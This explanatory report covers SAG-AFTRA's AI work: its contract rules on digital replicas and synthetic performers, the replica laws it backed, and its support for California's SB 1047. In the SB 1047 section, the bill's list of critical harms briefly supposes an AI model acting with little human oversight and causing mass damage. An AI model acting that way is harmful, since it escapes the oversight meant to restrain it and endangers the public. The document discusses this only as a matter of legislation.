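# SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of California's SB 1047 and its AI legislative agenda

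## What is SAG-AFTRA, and what has it won on AI through its contracts?

SAG-AFTRA is the US union of screen actors, stunt performers, singers, dancers, voiceover artists, puppeteers, DJs and broadcast journalists. It formed in 2012, when the Screen Actors Guild merged with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists. With 160,000 members, it is the largest union of its kind in the world, according to The News International. It belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions.

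In September 2024 the union urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Most of the union's AI work instead concerns digital replicas, computer-made versions of a real person's voice or likeness that are realistic enough to pass for that person. The union seeks rules on replicas by bargaining with employers for contract terms and lobbying legislators for laws.

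Those laws come in two kinds, which cover separate harms. Workplace AI laws govern how employers may use AI on workers or in place of them. They include the union's digital-replica measures (California's AB 2602 and AB 1836, and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act), which address harms such as a studio reusing an actor's face without permission. Frontier AI safety bills, such as SB 1047, require developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against large-scale harm to anyone, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid.

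### The 2023 strike

Film and television actors work under the TV/Theatrical Contracts, which the union negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The AMPTP bargains for the studios, streaming services and production companies. In July 2023, about 60,000 actors began a strike that lasted 118 days. Pay from streaming was a large part of the dispute, but Dalton (2023) reported in *SAG-AFTRA strike that crippled Hollywood is officially over* that AI was the most hard-fought issue.

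According to the Authors Guild, the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day, and then use the replicas for any purpose, including training AI systems. Fran Drescher, then the union's president, said that informed consent and compensation for AI copies were a "deal breaker". Informed consent here means that a performer agrees after learning specifically how a producer will use the replica. The two sides reached a tentative deal on November 8, 2023, and the actors went back to work.

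### The terms of the 2023 contract

The AI rules in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), its memorandum of agreement with the studios, depend on a few definitions. An employment-based replica is one that a producer makes in connection with a performer's job on a picture, with the performer's physical participation, typically in a scan. An independently created replica depicts a recognizable performer whom the producer has not hired for the picture. A studio might build one from old footage. A synthetic performer looks like a human actor but is not recognizable as any real one, and no human supplies its voice.

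| Use | Notice | Consent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica | 48 hours before the scan, or at hiring if that comes later | Separately signed, both for the scan and for new material the replica performs, with a "reasonably specific" description of the use | Scan time is work time. If the replica plays scenes in the performer's place, the performer's daily rate for each day those scenes would have taken, plus residuals (payments for later showings) |
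| Independently created replica | No fixed period | Signed before the use, with the same kind of description | Open to bargaining, with no minimum; pension and health contributions on top |
| Alteration of a recorded performance | No fixed period | Separately signed, with a description of the change | None set |
| Background actor's replica | Same 48-hour rule | Same as for an employment-based replica | A day's pay for a scan on a day without other work. Nothing more for background use in the same film, but a principal performer's minimum rate and residuals if the replica plays a principal role |
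| Synthetic performer | To the union | None in most cases | "Appropriate consideration, if any", which the union may bargain over |

The rules have important exemptions. A producer doesn't need consent to use an employment-based replica, or to alter a performance, if the result "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The rules on using these replicas also don't cover stunts that no human could perform without serious risk, or scenes in which the performer is unrecognizable, such as those with a masked character. Studios have long used digital doubles for both.

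The pay rules also have exceptions. If an actor in a major role on an hour-long television show works three days and the replica does the equivalent of three more, the actor gets nothing extra, because the original fee would have covered all six days. A producer owes nothing for using a replica to move an actor from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene the actor did play. Performers under Schedule F, the part of the contract for people on large flat fees, get no additional payment for the scan or for the replica's use in that film. When a producer does owe money for extra days, the producer estimates how many, but must do so in good faith and by objective criteria.

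The main exemption for independently created replicas is for uses that the First Amendment protects, which can include satire, parody, docudramas and biographical films. Producers don't need consent for these. Many digital alterations are also exempt because they amount to ordinary post-production, such as changes to wardrobe, timing, pitch or continuity, and noise reduction. Producers can also make changes for a particular market, such as replacing dialogue about a plane crash in the version for airlines. In 2023 the exemptions also covered dubbing, so a studio could change an actor's lip movements and voice to fit another language without the actor's consent.

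The background rules do not apply to "tiling", in which a studio duplicates footage of a crowd to make it look larger. But a studio cannot fill its whole crowd with replicas, because producers must still hire humans for the number of background jobs the contract covers, according to SAG-AFTRA's member guide, *Digital Replicas 101*. If a producer alters a background actor's face and adds dialogue so the actor appears to speak, the actor moves up to a day performer's rate.

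The rules on synthetic performers were the weakest. The producer had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over what payment, "if any", was appropriate, so the payment could be zero. The rule did not cover non-human characters. The producer needed a real actor's consent, and had to bargain with that actor directly, only if the producer typed the actor's name and a facial feature into an AI system (for example, to request a particular star's eyes) and the result was recognizable.

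If a studio breaks any of these rules for principal performers, the performer or the union can take the claim to arbitration. The arbitrator can award only money and cannot order the studio to take the replica out of the film.

### A worked example: the sequel

A studio might hire an actor for a thriller and scan her. Two years later, it might want to put her replica in the sequel without hiring her.

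Her consent for the thriller does not cover the sequel. The studio has to give her a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do in the sequel and get her signature before using it. The studio could not have collected that signature when it first hired her, so a clause in her original contract consenting to replica use in all sequels would have no effect.

The one exception is for a project that the studio specifically identifies as part of a set, such as a trilogy. If the studio had hired her for such a project, it could have asked at the start for consent to all the films, with a description of the intended use in each. Even then, her consent for a later film counts only if the studio also employs her on that film, or if she has died by the time production begins. Since the studio in this example does not plan to hire her, it must ask again. If she has died without consenting,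 it must ask whoever controls her rights, or the union if it cannot find that person. The trilogy exception does not apply to background actors.

The studio must also bargain with her separately over pay for the sequel. She must get at least the day performer rate, plus residuals where they apply. This is a weaker guarantee than she had on the thriller, where the studio had to pay her for every day the replica's scenes would have taken her. The agreement contains no such day count for the sequel, so anything above the minimum depends on how much the studio wants her and how good her agent is. If the replica is used in a video game instead, the minimums in the union's video game contract apply.

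If she was on Schedule F for the thriller, she isn't guaranteed even a minimum payment. The agreement requires no additional compensation for such a performer, and the union's guide describes any further payment as "subject to individual bargaining". But the studio still needs her signature, and she can refuse to sign until it offers a fee.

### The ratification fight

Members ratified the contract on December 5, 2023, by 78.33% to 21.67% on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA. Every member could vote, including the many who had not been on strike. Support was lower than among screenwriters, who had approved their own deal almost unanimously two months earlier. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, guessed that 99% of members would have voted yes if AI had not been an issue.

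Shaan Sharma, an actor who sat on both the negotiating committee and the national board, said in a report carried by WEMU (2023), a public radio station, that the committee had "knowingly accepted" AI terms with loopholes. He also objected to treating agreement at hiring as consent, because an actor who needs the job will sign whatever comes with it. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). "It's coercion."

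Sharma had a point about the film an actor is being hired for. The agreement lets a producer put the request for consent in the employment contract, and nothing in the replica rules stops the producer from hiring someone more agreeable. The objection is much weaker for later films, because producers can't collect consent for those at hiring. Sharma also warned that a studio could get an actor to agree "for a buck". The day rate usually prevents that when a scanned actor's replica is used in a sequel, but nothing in the 2023 contract prevented it for independently created replicas.

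TheWrap, a Hollywood trade outlet, reported that Matthew Modine, one of nine members of the 75-seat board to vote against the deal, wanted negotiators to go back and tighten the rules on consent. The actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman, who advised the union on AI, was more worried about synthetic performers. She said in TheWrap's *Justine Bateman Slams SAG-AFTRA Deal's AI Provisions* that members should approve the contract only "if they don't want to work anymore". The contract did not forbid studios to replace actors with synthetic performers, and consent rules do not help an actor who is replaced without being copied.

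The negotiators did not claim to have solved this. Crabtree-Ireland said that no strike, however long, would have stopped AI, and that staying out longer would not have given the union more leverage. Drescher argued for getting some language into the contract and seeking more later, since without it there would be "nowhere to start to build".

### Video games, and the 2026 contract

The union's next major dispute over AI was with video game companies, which bargain under a separate contract. More than 98% of voting members had authorized a strike, and SAG-AFTRA described the two sides as "far apart" on AI protections. The dispute ended with a new agreement, which members ratified in July 2025. In *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit singled out the agreement's treatment of AI as the notable change.

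By the time the film and television contract came up again in 2026, an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood had drawn wide publicity. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reported that the union was seeking a tax under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role, which would take away the savings. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

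The union instead got a test for when producers can use synthetic performers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers declare that they have no plans to give a human part to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" to the picture compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica matters because a producer who says a scene is too dangerous for a human must still explain why a replica, which requires consent and pay, would not do. Producers must also follow a strict schedule of notice and bargaining. If they break these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

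The two sides did not define "significant additional value", which weakens the provision. The phrase refers to value to the motion picture, which suggests that saving money is not enough, but an arbitrator will have to decide. Crabtree-Ireland presents the vagueness as an advantage because a studio that cannot predict the ruling takes a risk, and he expects the process to hold up a production for about a month. This could deter studios while synthetic actors are a novelty, but a few rulings in the studios' favor would remove much of the uncertainty.

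On replicas the union filled several holes in the 2023 text:

- A replica that a studio makes from footage of the picture itself, without a scan, now counts as employment-based. The old definition required physical participation, which gave studios room to argue that such replicas fell outside it.
- Independently created replicas now carry a minimum payment, the day performer rate, and can earn residuals. Sharma's one-dollar deal is no longer possible.
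- "As scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day of performing the scene, so a studio cannot rewrite the scene afterwards and call the alteration scripted.
- Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica will require consent, for pictures that start filming on or after July 1, 2027.
- Studios cannot use replicas to replace striking performers where the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.
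- A studio that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that owner accepts the same rules in writing.

Studios also need an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, though they do not have to volunteer it. Drescher's plan to return for more had worked fairly well here, but it did less for actors whose performances become training data. A studio that licenses performances to an outside company to train a commercial AI system open to the public must notify the union and, on request, discuss payment, again "if any". The notice requirement does not apply to a studio that trains its own system.

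Members ratified the contract on June 4, 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favor, according to the union's magazine (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so roughly 17% of them voted yes, compared with 30% in 2023. With no strike in prospect, many members may not have bothered to vote, so the lopsided result is poor evidence that the critics of 2023 had changed their minds. The contract runs until June 30, 2030, and binds only the producers who sign it, so it does not cover a non-signatory who fakes an actor's voice for an online advertisement.

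## What do the digital-replica laws backed by the union do?

A statute can bind people whom the union's contracts do not cover, such as a small audiobook publisher that hires non-union narrators or a stranger who uses a performer's recordings to clone their voice. It can also protect people who are not union members. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* that AB 2602 protected "not only SAG-AFTRA performers but all performers".

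### AB 2602: contracts with living performers

Assembly member Ash Kalra introduced AB 2602, which deals with employers, and SAG-AFTRA sponsored it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024), Kalra complained that some entertainment contracts handed over full use of a performer's voice and likeness forever.

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, makes a clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

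1. The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The clause has no "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A missing description doesn't count against the employer if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the fundamental character of what the person recorded.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document the person signed or initialed, nor a union whose collective bargaining agreement expressly addresses replicas.

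A clause fails only if it meets all three conditions, so an employer needs to avoid just one of them. SAG-AFTRA's summary describes a stricter law, under which a replica clause is valid only if it both contains a specific description and was negotiated by a performer who had a lawyer or a union. *In a Single Day, California Enacts Five Bills Tackling Digital Replicas* (2024), by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes the discrepancy and finds the stricter reading in statements from Kalra and on the governor's website as well. It concludes that either safeguard alone keeps the clause enforceable, and the statutory wording is hard to read any other way.

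Suppose a non-union narrator with no lawyer agrees to record one audiobook, and her contract reads: "Publisher may create a digital replica of Narrator's voice and use it in any production, in any medium, forever." The publisher then uses the replica to narrate ten more books. The clause meets all three conditions, so the publisher cannot rely on it. The replica replaces work she would otherwise have done in person. "Any production" does not describe specific uses, and ten new books go well beyond a contract for one. She also had no lawyer or union representing her. If the publisher had only used the replica to fix a mispronounced word in the original book, the exception in the second condition would probably have allowed it to rely on the clause.

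If a lawyer had negotiated her replica rights and she had signed clear commercial terms, the clause would be enforceable, however vague its description of the uses. It would also be enforceable if she had no lawyer but the publisher had written "to narrate the next ten books in this series". On the union's reading, neither clause would be enforceable.

For actors working under the union's film and television contract, the third condition is never met, so AB 2602 adds nothing to the consent rules they already have. It mainly helps people with no union and no lawyer, and only against vague clauses. An employer with a strong bargaining position can still write a precise clause that gives it extensive rights to use a performer's digital replica. The law imposes no fine. It makes the offending clause unenforceable and leaves the rest of the contract in force, so a performer who wants money must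 sue on some other ground.

The bill's limited reach may explain why it met so little resistance. The Assembly passed it 62–0 and the Senate 37–1. The Senate Judiciary Committee recorded no opposition, and the record industry's trade association supported it. Studios already met the third condition whenever they hired under the 2023 contract.

### AB 1836: performers who have died

California already required anyone who used a dead celebrity's face or voice on merchandise or in advertising to get the rights holder's consent, for 70 years after the death. But the statute exempted "expressive works", including plays, books, films, television programs and music. The makers of *Rogue One* (2016) therefore did not need permission under the statute to recreate Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, as his old *Star Wars* character, though they did get it from his estate.

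The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) requires prior consent to produce, distribute or make available a digital replica of a "deceased personality" in an audiovisual work or sound recording. A deceased personality is someone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or because of it, so the law doesn't cover most people.

Consent comes from whoever received the rights by will or contract. If the performer left no instructions, the rights pass to the spouse, children and grandchildren, then to the parents. Those of these relatives who consent must together hold more than half of the rights. If there are no such relatives, the rights end. Heirs must also register their claim with the state, and they cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered.

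A violator owes $10,000 or the rights holder's actual damages, whichever is greater. The $10,000 minimum might deter someone making a fan film, but it is negligible in a studio budget. A studio has more to fear from actual damages, which could include the fee the estate would have charged.

The law allows replicas without consent in these cases:

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
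- portrayals of the person as himself or herself in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even a partly fictional one, unless the maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these works

A biographical film could therefore use a replica of Peter Cushing to portray him without his heirs' consent, but a new space adventure would need their consent to use one as an admiral.

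AB 1836 kept the old exemption for expressive works, although Perkins Coie wrote that the bill "eliminates" it. The exemption still covers everything it did before except digital replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings. For example, a human actor can play a dead star, or a novelist can write about one, without anyone's consent.

The studios fought this bill harder than AB 2602 because it affected the content of films. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records the objection of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the studios' lobbying group. An earlier draft allowed its exceptions only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". The MPA argued that this wording made the exceptions nearly useless, since a filmmaker would have to win a constitutional argument before relying on one. Heirs who disliked an unflattering true story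 could threaten to sue to stop it.

The MPA had good reason to want certainty, since the committee itself called the case law "at best, uncertain". In 1977 the US Supreme Court allowed a human cannonball to sue a broadcaster that had shown his entire act on the news. In 2001 California's highest court protected works that transform a celebrity's likeness into something new, but not those that merely take its economic value. A replica built to be as lifelike as possible may be hard to defend as transformative, even when the film around it is original.

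The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to delete the First Amendment wording. She also narrowed the exception for people portrayed as themselves from any audiovisual work to documentary, historical and biographical uses, but expressly allowed some fictionalization. The MPA then became neutral on the bill.

The statute still has a drafting problem, because an older sentence limits liability to uses in products, services and advertising. A studio might argue that a character in a film doesn't fall into any of these categories. A court would probably reject that argument, since accepting it would leave the new rule with almost no effect.

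Governor Newsom signed both bills on September 17, 2024, at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, with Drescher beside him. He had not yet decided whether to sign SB 1047, and some suspected that the ceremony was meant to soften a veto. SAG-AFTRA credited its secretary-treasurer, Joely Fisher, with lobbying the governor's office, and its Los Angeles president, Jodi Long, with testifying for AB 1836.

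### The NO FAKES Act

AB 2602 and AB 1836 do little for a living performer when a stranger makes a digital replica of them. AB 2602 covers only people who have a contract with the replica's maker, and AB 1836 covers only people who have died. The federal NO FAKES Act would protect everyone in the country from replicas made by strangers, famous or not.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version of S. 4591 in June 2026. That version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give each person a property right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could license this right but not sell it while alive, and they could not lose it in a bankruptcy. A license would last at most ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the uses. Having a lawyer would not excuse a vague description. On this point, the bill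 matches the union's description of AB 2602 more closely than AB 2602 itself does. Licenses for minors would last at most five years, end at age 18, and need a court's approval. Where a union contract addresses replicas, its terms would apply instead of these license rules.

After death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years, if they showed recent authorized public use of the voice or likeness. The committee's amendments make renewal easy for performers' families, because a film or recording that is still on sale counts as use.

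#### Who would be liable

The bill applies to people who make a replica public without permission, so someone who clones a voice and keeps the result private would not be liable. It also covers products and services designed or marketed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specific people. A general-purpose video generator would not be covered merely because someone could misuse it.

Individuals and ordinary companies would be liable only if they knew that the replica was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out. Platforms would generally become liable after receiving a notice and failing to act on it. The damages depend on who broke the rules:

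| Violator | Minimum damages for an unauthorized replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that tried in good faith to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

A victim could claim actual damages plus the violator's profits if these came to more, and a court could add punitive damages for willful violations. Labeling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defense.

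#### Notice, takedown and counter-notice

Suppose someone posts a fake video of an actor endorsing a diet pill. The actor, or someone acting for her, can send the platform a signed notice that identifies the video and states a good-faith belief that it is unauthorized and that no exception applies. The platform must then remove the video as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. If the site mainly hosts users' uploads, it must also remove later uploads of the same file, matched by digital fingerprint. The actor can also get a subpoena from a court clerk requiring the platform to identify the uploader.

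An uploader who thinks the video is lawful can send a counter-notice. It must include a signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to a lawsuit in federal court. If the actor doesn't sue, the platform may restore the video after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to.

Anyone who knowingly lies in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies would count as a knowing lie.

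The exceptions resemble those in AB 1836 and cover news, documentary and biographical portrayals, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses. None covers sexually explicit replicas. The amended bill also protects someone whose digital character resembles an unknown person purely by coincidence, which could matter to producers of synthetic performers.

#### The effect on state law

The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but it exempts state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. AB 2602 and AB 1836 took effect one day earlier, so both would remain in force. States could still pass new laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. They could not set stronger rules than Congress does for replicas in films, songs or games, so the union would give up the chance to win such rules in California.

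#### Progress in Congress

The bill began as a discussion draft in 2023. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025, but it did not pass (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate version of May 20, 2026 had eight sponsors from each party, led by Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn. On June 18 the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously by voice vote, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight.

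It then stalled on the Senate floor. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it on September 30, and described the clash as part of a long feud with Blackburn over AI regulation. He objected again on November 17. One senator's objection can stop a bill when its supporters try to pass it by unanimous consent. An ordinary vote would get around him, but it takes floor time. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

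### The free-speech dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has opposed the NO FAKES Act since its earlier versions. It argues that platforms will take down lawful speech to avoid liability, that automated filters cannot recognize parody, and that the bill's subpoenas would expose anonymous critics without a judge's review. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also warns that the bill would chill protected expression.

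The sponsors reply that they have addressed this. Coons said the new version strengthens protections "without compromising Americans' free speech rights", according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The union gathered 16,000 members' signatures on a letter supporting the bill, and Sean Astin, who succeeded Drescher as president in 2025, testified for it.

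The exceptions protect a satirist who gets to court, but the critics' stronger point is that platforms have reason to delete lawful parody before then. A platform owes nothing for removing a lawful parody, but risks at least $25,000 if it leaves up an unlawful replica after a notice. If the platform reasonably believed the material was not a replica at all, it is liable only for actual damages. That limit does not apply if it recognized the replica but reasonably mistook it for satire. To get a deleted video restored, the satirist must find a notary and agree to a possible lawsuit, and the platform may still refuse.

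The sponsors' best answer is the penalty for careless notices, which should make agents and estates think before sending notices in bulk, though a satirist would have to sue to collect it. The fingerprint rule is also narrower than a general filter, because a platform only has to look for copies of a file that someone has already reported. But a fingerprint match doesn't show whether the copy appears inside a news report or a critic's video. Requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice would answer much of the objection without weakening the performer's right to sue.

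### SB 683 and AB 412

California's right-of-publicity law for the living lets people sue over the unauthorized commercial use of their name, voice or likeness for the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus profits, but damages come long after a fake advertisement has spread. SB 683, which Newsom signed in 2025, lets the victim ask a court for an early order to stop the use. A defendant ordered to take material down generally has two business days to do so. The victim still has to find the defendant and go to court, which is harder than sending a notice under the NO FAKES Act.

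AB 412 concerned an earlier step, the use of creative work to train AI models. Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, and SAG-AFTRA co-sponsored it with the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. The last version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), would have let a copyright owner ask an AI developer whether it had trained a model on particular registered works. The developer would have had 30 days to check its records and reply with a list of any it found. A developer that failed to answer, even after a further 30-day warning, would have owed at least $1,000 for each day of delay. Models trained entirely on licensed or freely available public datasets would have been exempt.

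The bill would have helped actors less than the union's sponsorship suggests, because only the copyright owner could make a request, and a film's copyright usually belongs to the studio. Musicians and voice artists who own their recordings would have gained more.

Technology and broadband trade groups opposed AB 412, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Writing for EFF, Mullin argued in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that developers could not practically comply. "Impossible" seems too strong for a developer that kept good records and received a registration number. But the bill did not require owners to supply a copy of the work in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have had to search billions of files without a copy it could easily compare them with.

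AB 412 passed the Assembly 45–16 in May 2025 and cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee 12–0 in June 2026. On August 13 the Senate Appropriations Committee held it without a vote on its merits, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The session has since ended, so the union and its allies would need a new bill to try again.

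## What was SB 1047, and how did the union and Hollywood artists campaign for it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes, not to protect performers' work or likenesses. SAG-AFTRA had never before campaigned for an AI bill outside its own industry, according to *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* (Lovely, 2024).

SB 1047 offered performers almost nothing that it did not offer everyone else, which seems to set it apart from the other AI bills the union supported, though two come close. Variety's *SAG-AFTRA Urges Gavin Newsom to Sign Law Punishing ‘Deep Fake’ Videos* (2019) reported the union's support for AB 602, which targeted sexually explicit deepfakes of anyone who had not consented. But the union's director at the time argued for it by saying that people were exploiting members. In September 2024 the union also joined the Transparency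 Coalition (2024) in asking Newsom to sign AB 2013, a bill on the data that developers use to train AI. That bill reached well beyond entertainment, but performers' recordings can be training data.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also applied to developers who further trained such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. Lovely expected the law to cover a handful of developers in the near future.

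The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime for a human (one involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence)
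- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm did not count if a chatbot gave a terrorist only information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere.

| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan, with a redacted copy for the public |
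| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place |
| Every year | Review the plan, hire an outside auditor (from 2026), publish a redacted audit report, and send the attorney general a compliance statement signed by a senior officer |
| Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general |

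SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, but it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

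The attorney general would have enforced these requirements in court. Suppose a company had spent $200 million on computing to train a model and skipped the required tests, and criminals had then used the model to shut down a regional power grid. The company could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million, for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The court could also have awarded damages. If skipping the tests had caused no harm or imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a court order, but not that penalty.

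SB 1047 would have barred AI developers from stopping their employees from reporting violations or dangerous models to the state, or retaliating against those who did. The protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing the risks. This was the closest the bill came to a workplace AI law, but the workers it protected were those who build AI.

The bill contained no rule on digital replicas or on replacing workers with AI. Voice-cloning tools cost far less to train than the bill's $100 million threshold, so it would not have covered them. Even if someone had used a covered model to clone an actor's voice, the harm would have fallen far short of what the bill called "critical harm." The bill would have given labor organizations a place on a panel to plan a public computing cluster, if the state found money for it.

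### The union's letter to Newsom

Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, by 48–16 and 30–9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. On September 10, SAG-AFTRA called on its members to support the bill. The next day, Lovely published the union's letter to the governor in The Verge, a technology news site.

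In its letter, the union wrote that the bill would make developers test for and guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of bioweapons. "SAG-AFTRA knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses," it wrote, citing deepfake pornography of its members and the theft of their likenesses. It concluded that policymakers had a responsibility to protect members and the public, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step".

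The members' experience is good evidence for part of this argument. People were abusing deepfake tools long before laws addressed it, and the companies involved did not voluntarily prevent it. Performers had been asking for legal protection since at least 2019. People who watched this happen have reason to want rules in place before the next kind of harm.

But a fake video is not evidence that AI can help kill thousands of people. Someone can make a deepfake with a cheap tool and a few photographs, while making a bioweapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. Actors have no special knowledge of how much easier an AI model could make that, so the union needed testimony from people who study or build these systems. The National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a group that helps elect progressive women, wrote to Newsom at about the same time and cited warnings from such experts.

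The word "measured" was fair, because the bill let developers choose their own safeguards and required them to take reasonable care. It was less clearly a first step towards protecting members in their work, because it did nothing about the deepfakes and stolen likenesses in the letter. It might have helped indirectly by showing that a state could regulate big AI companies. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, told Lovely that she saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold those companies accountable.

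The union continued its other work during the campaign, sending comments on digital replicas to two federal agencies in the same month, according to SAG-AFTRA's timeline.

On September 19, several organizations, including other performers' groups, asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013 in a letter posted by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA 2024).

### The artists' open letter

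On September 24 a group of Hollywood figures published their own letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) reported more than 125 signatures at its release. Five days later the sponsors of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted more than 180 artists among the bill's supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The signatories included directors, producers and songwriters as well as actors. One of them wrote the letter, an anonymous person in contact with the group told Lovely.

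The artists thanked Newsom for signing AB 2602 and AB 1836 a week earlier. They wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about "protecting everyone". Unlike the union, they did not base their argument on what had happened to performers. They relied on a letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies, who had warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier. The artists wrote that such threats were no longer "the stuff of science fiction".

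They also told Newsom that 77% of Californians approved of the bill, Deadline reported. Few voters follow legislation this technical, so a poll's result depends heavily on how the pollster describes the bill. More pointedly, the artists wrote, "We voted for you," and asked Newsom to stand up for everyone, not only "a few Silicon Valley giants". Several of them had backed him in the 2021 recall election, and the director J.J. Abrams had donated $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

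The union's top officers, Drescher, Crabtree-Ireland and Joely Fisher, all signed the open letter, as did 12 members of the national board, including Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell. But the letter came from individuals, many of whom had no role in running the union, and SAG-AFTRA had already given its official position in its own letter.

The individuals had different reasons. Astin sent Newsom a personal letter the same afternoon, arguing that the state still needed SB 1047 because no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models and the computing clusters behind them. He was right that the replica bills did not.

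The comedian Adam Conover supported the bill in a video because he thought the billionaires running the AI industry were creating real risks and doing too little about them. He dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". Someone can hold both views, since most of the bill's critical harms involve a person misusing a model. But the bill also covered models that cause harm with little human oversight, which is closer to the scenario Conover mocked.

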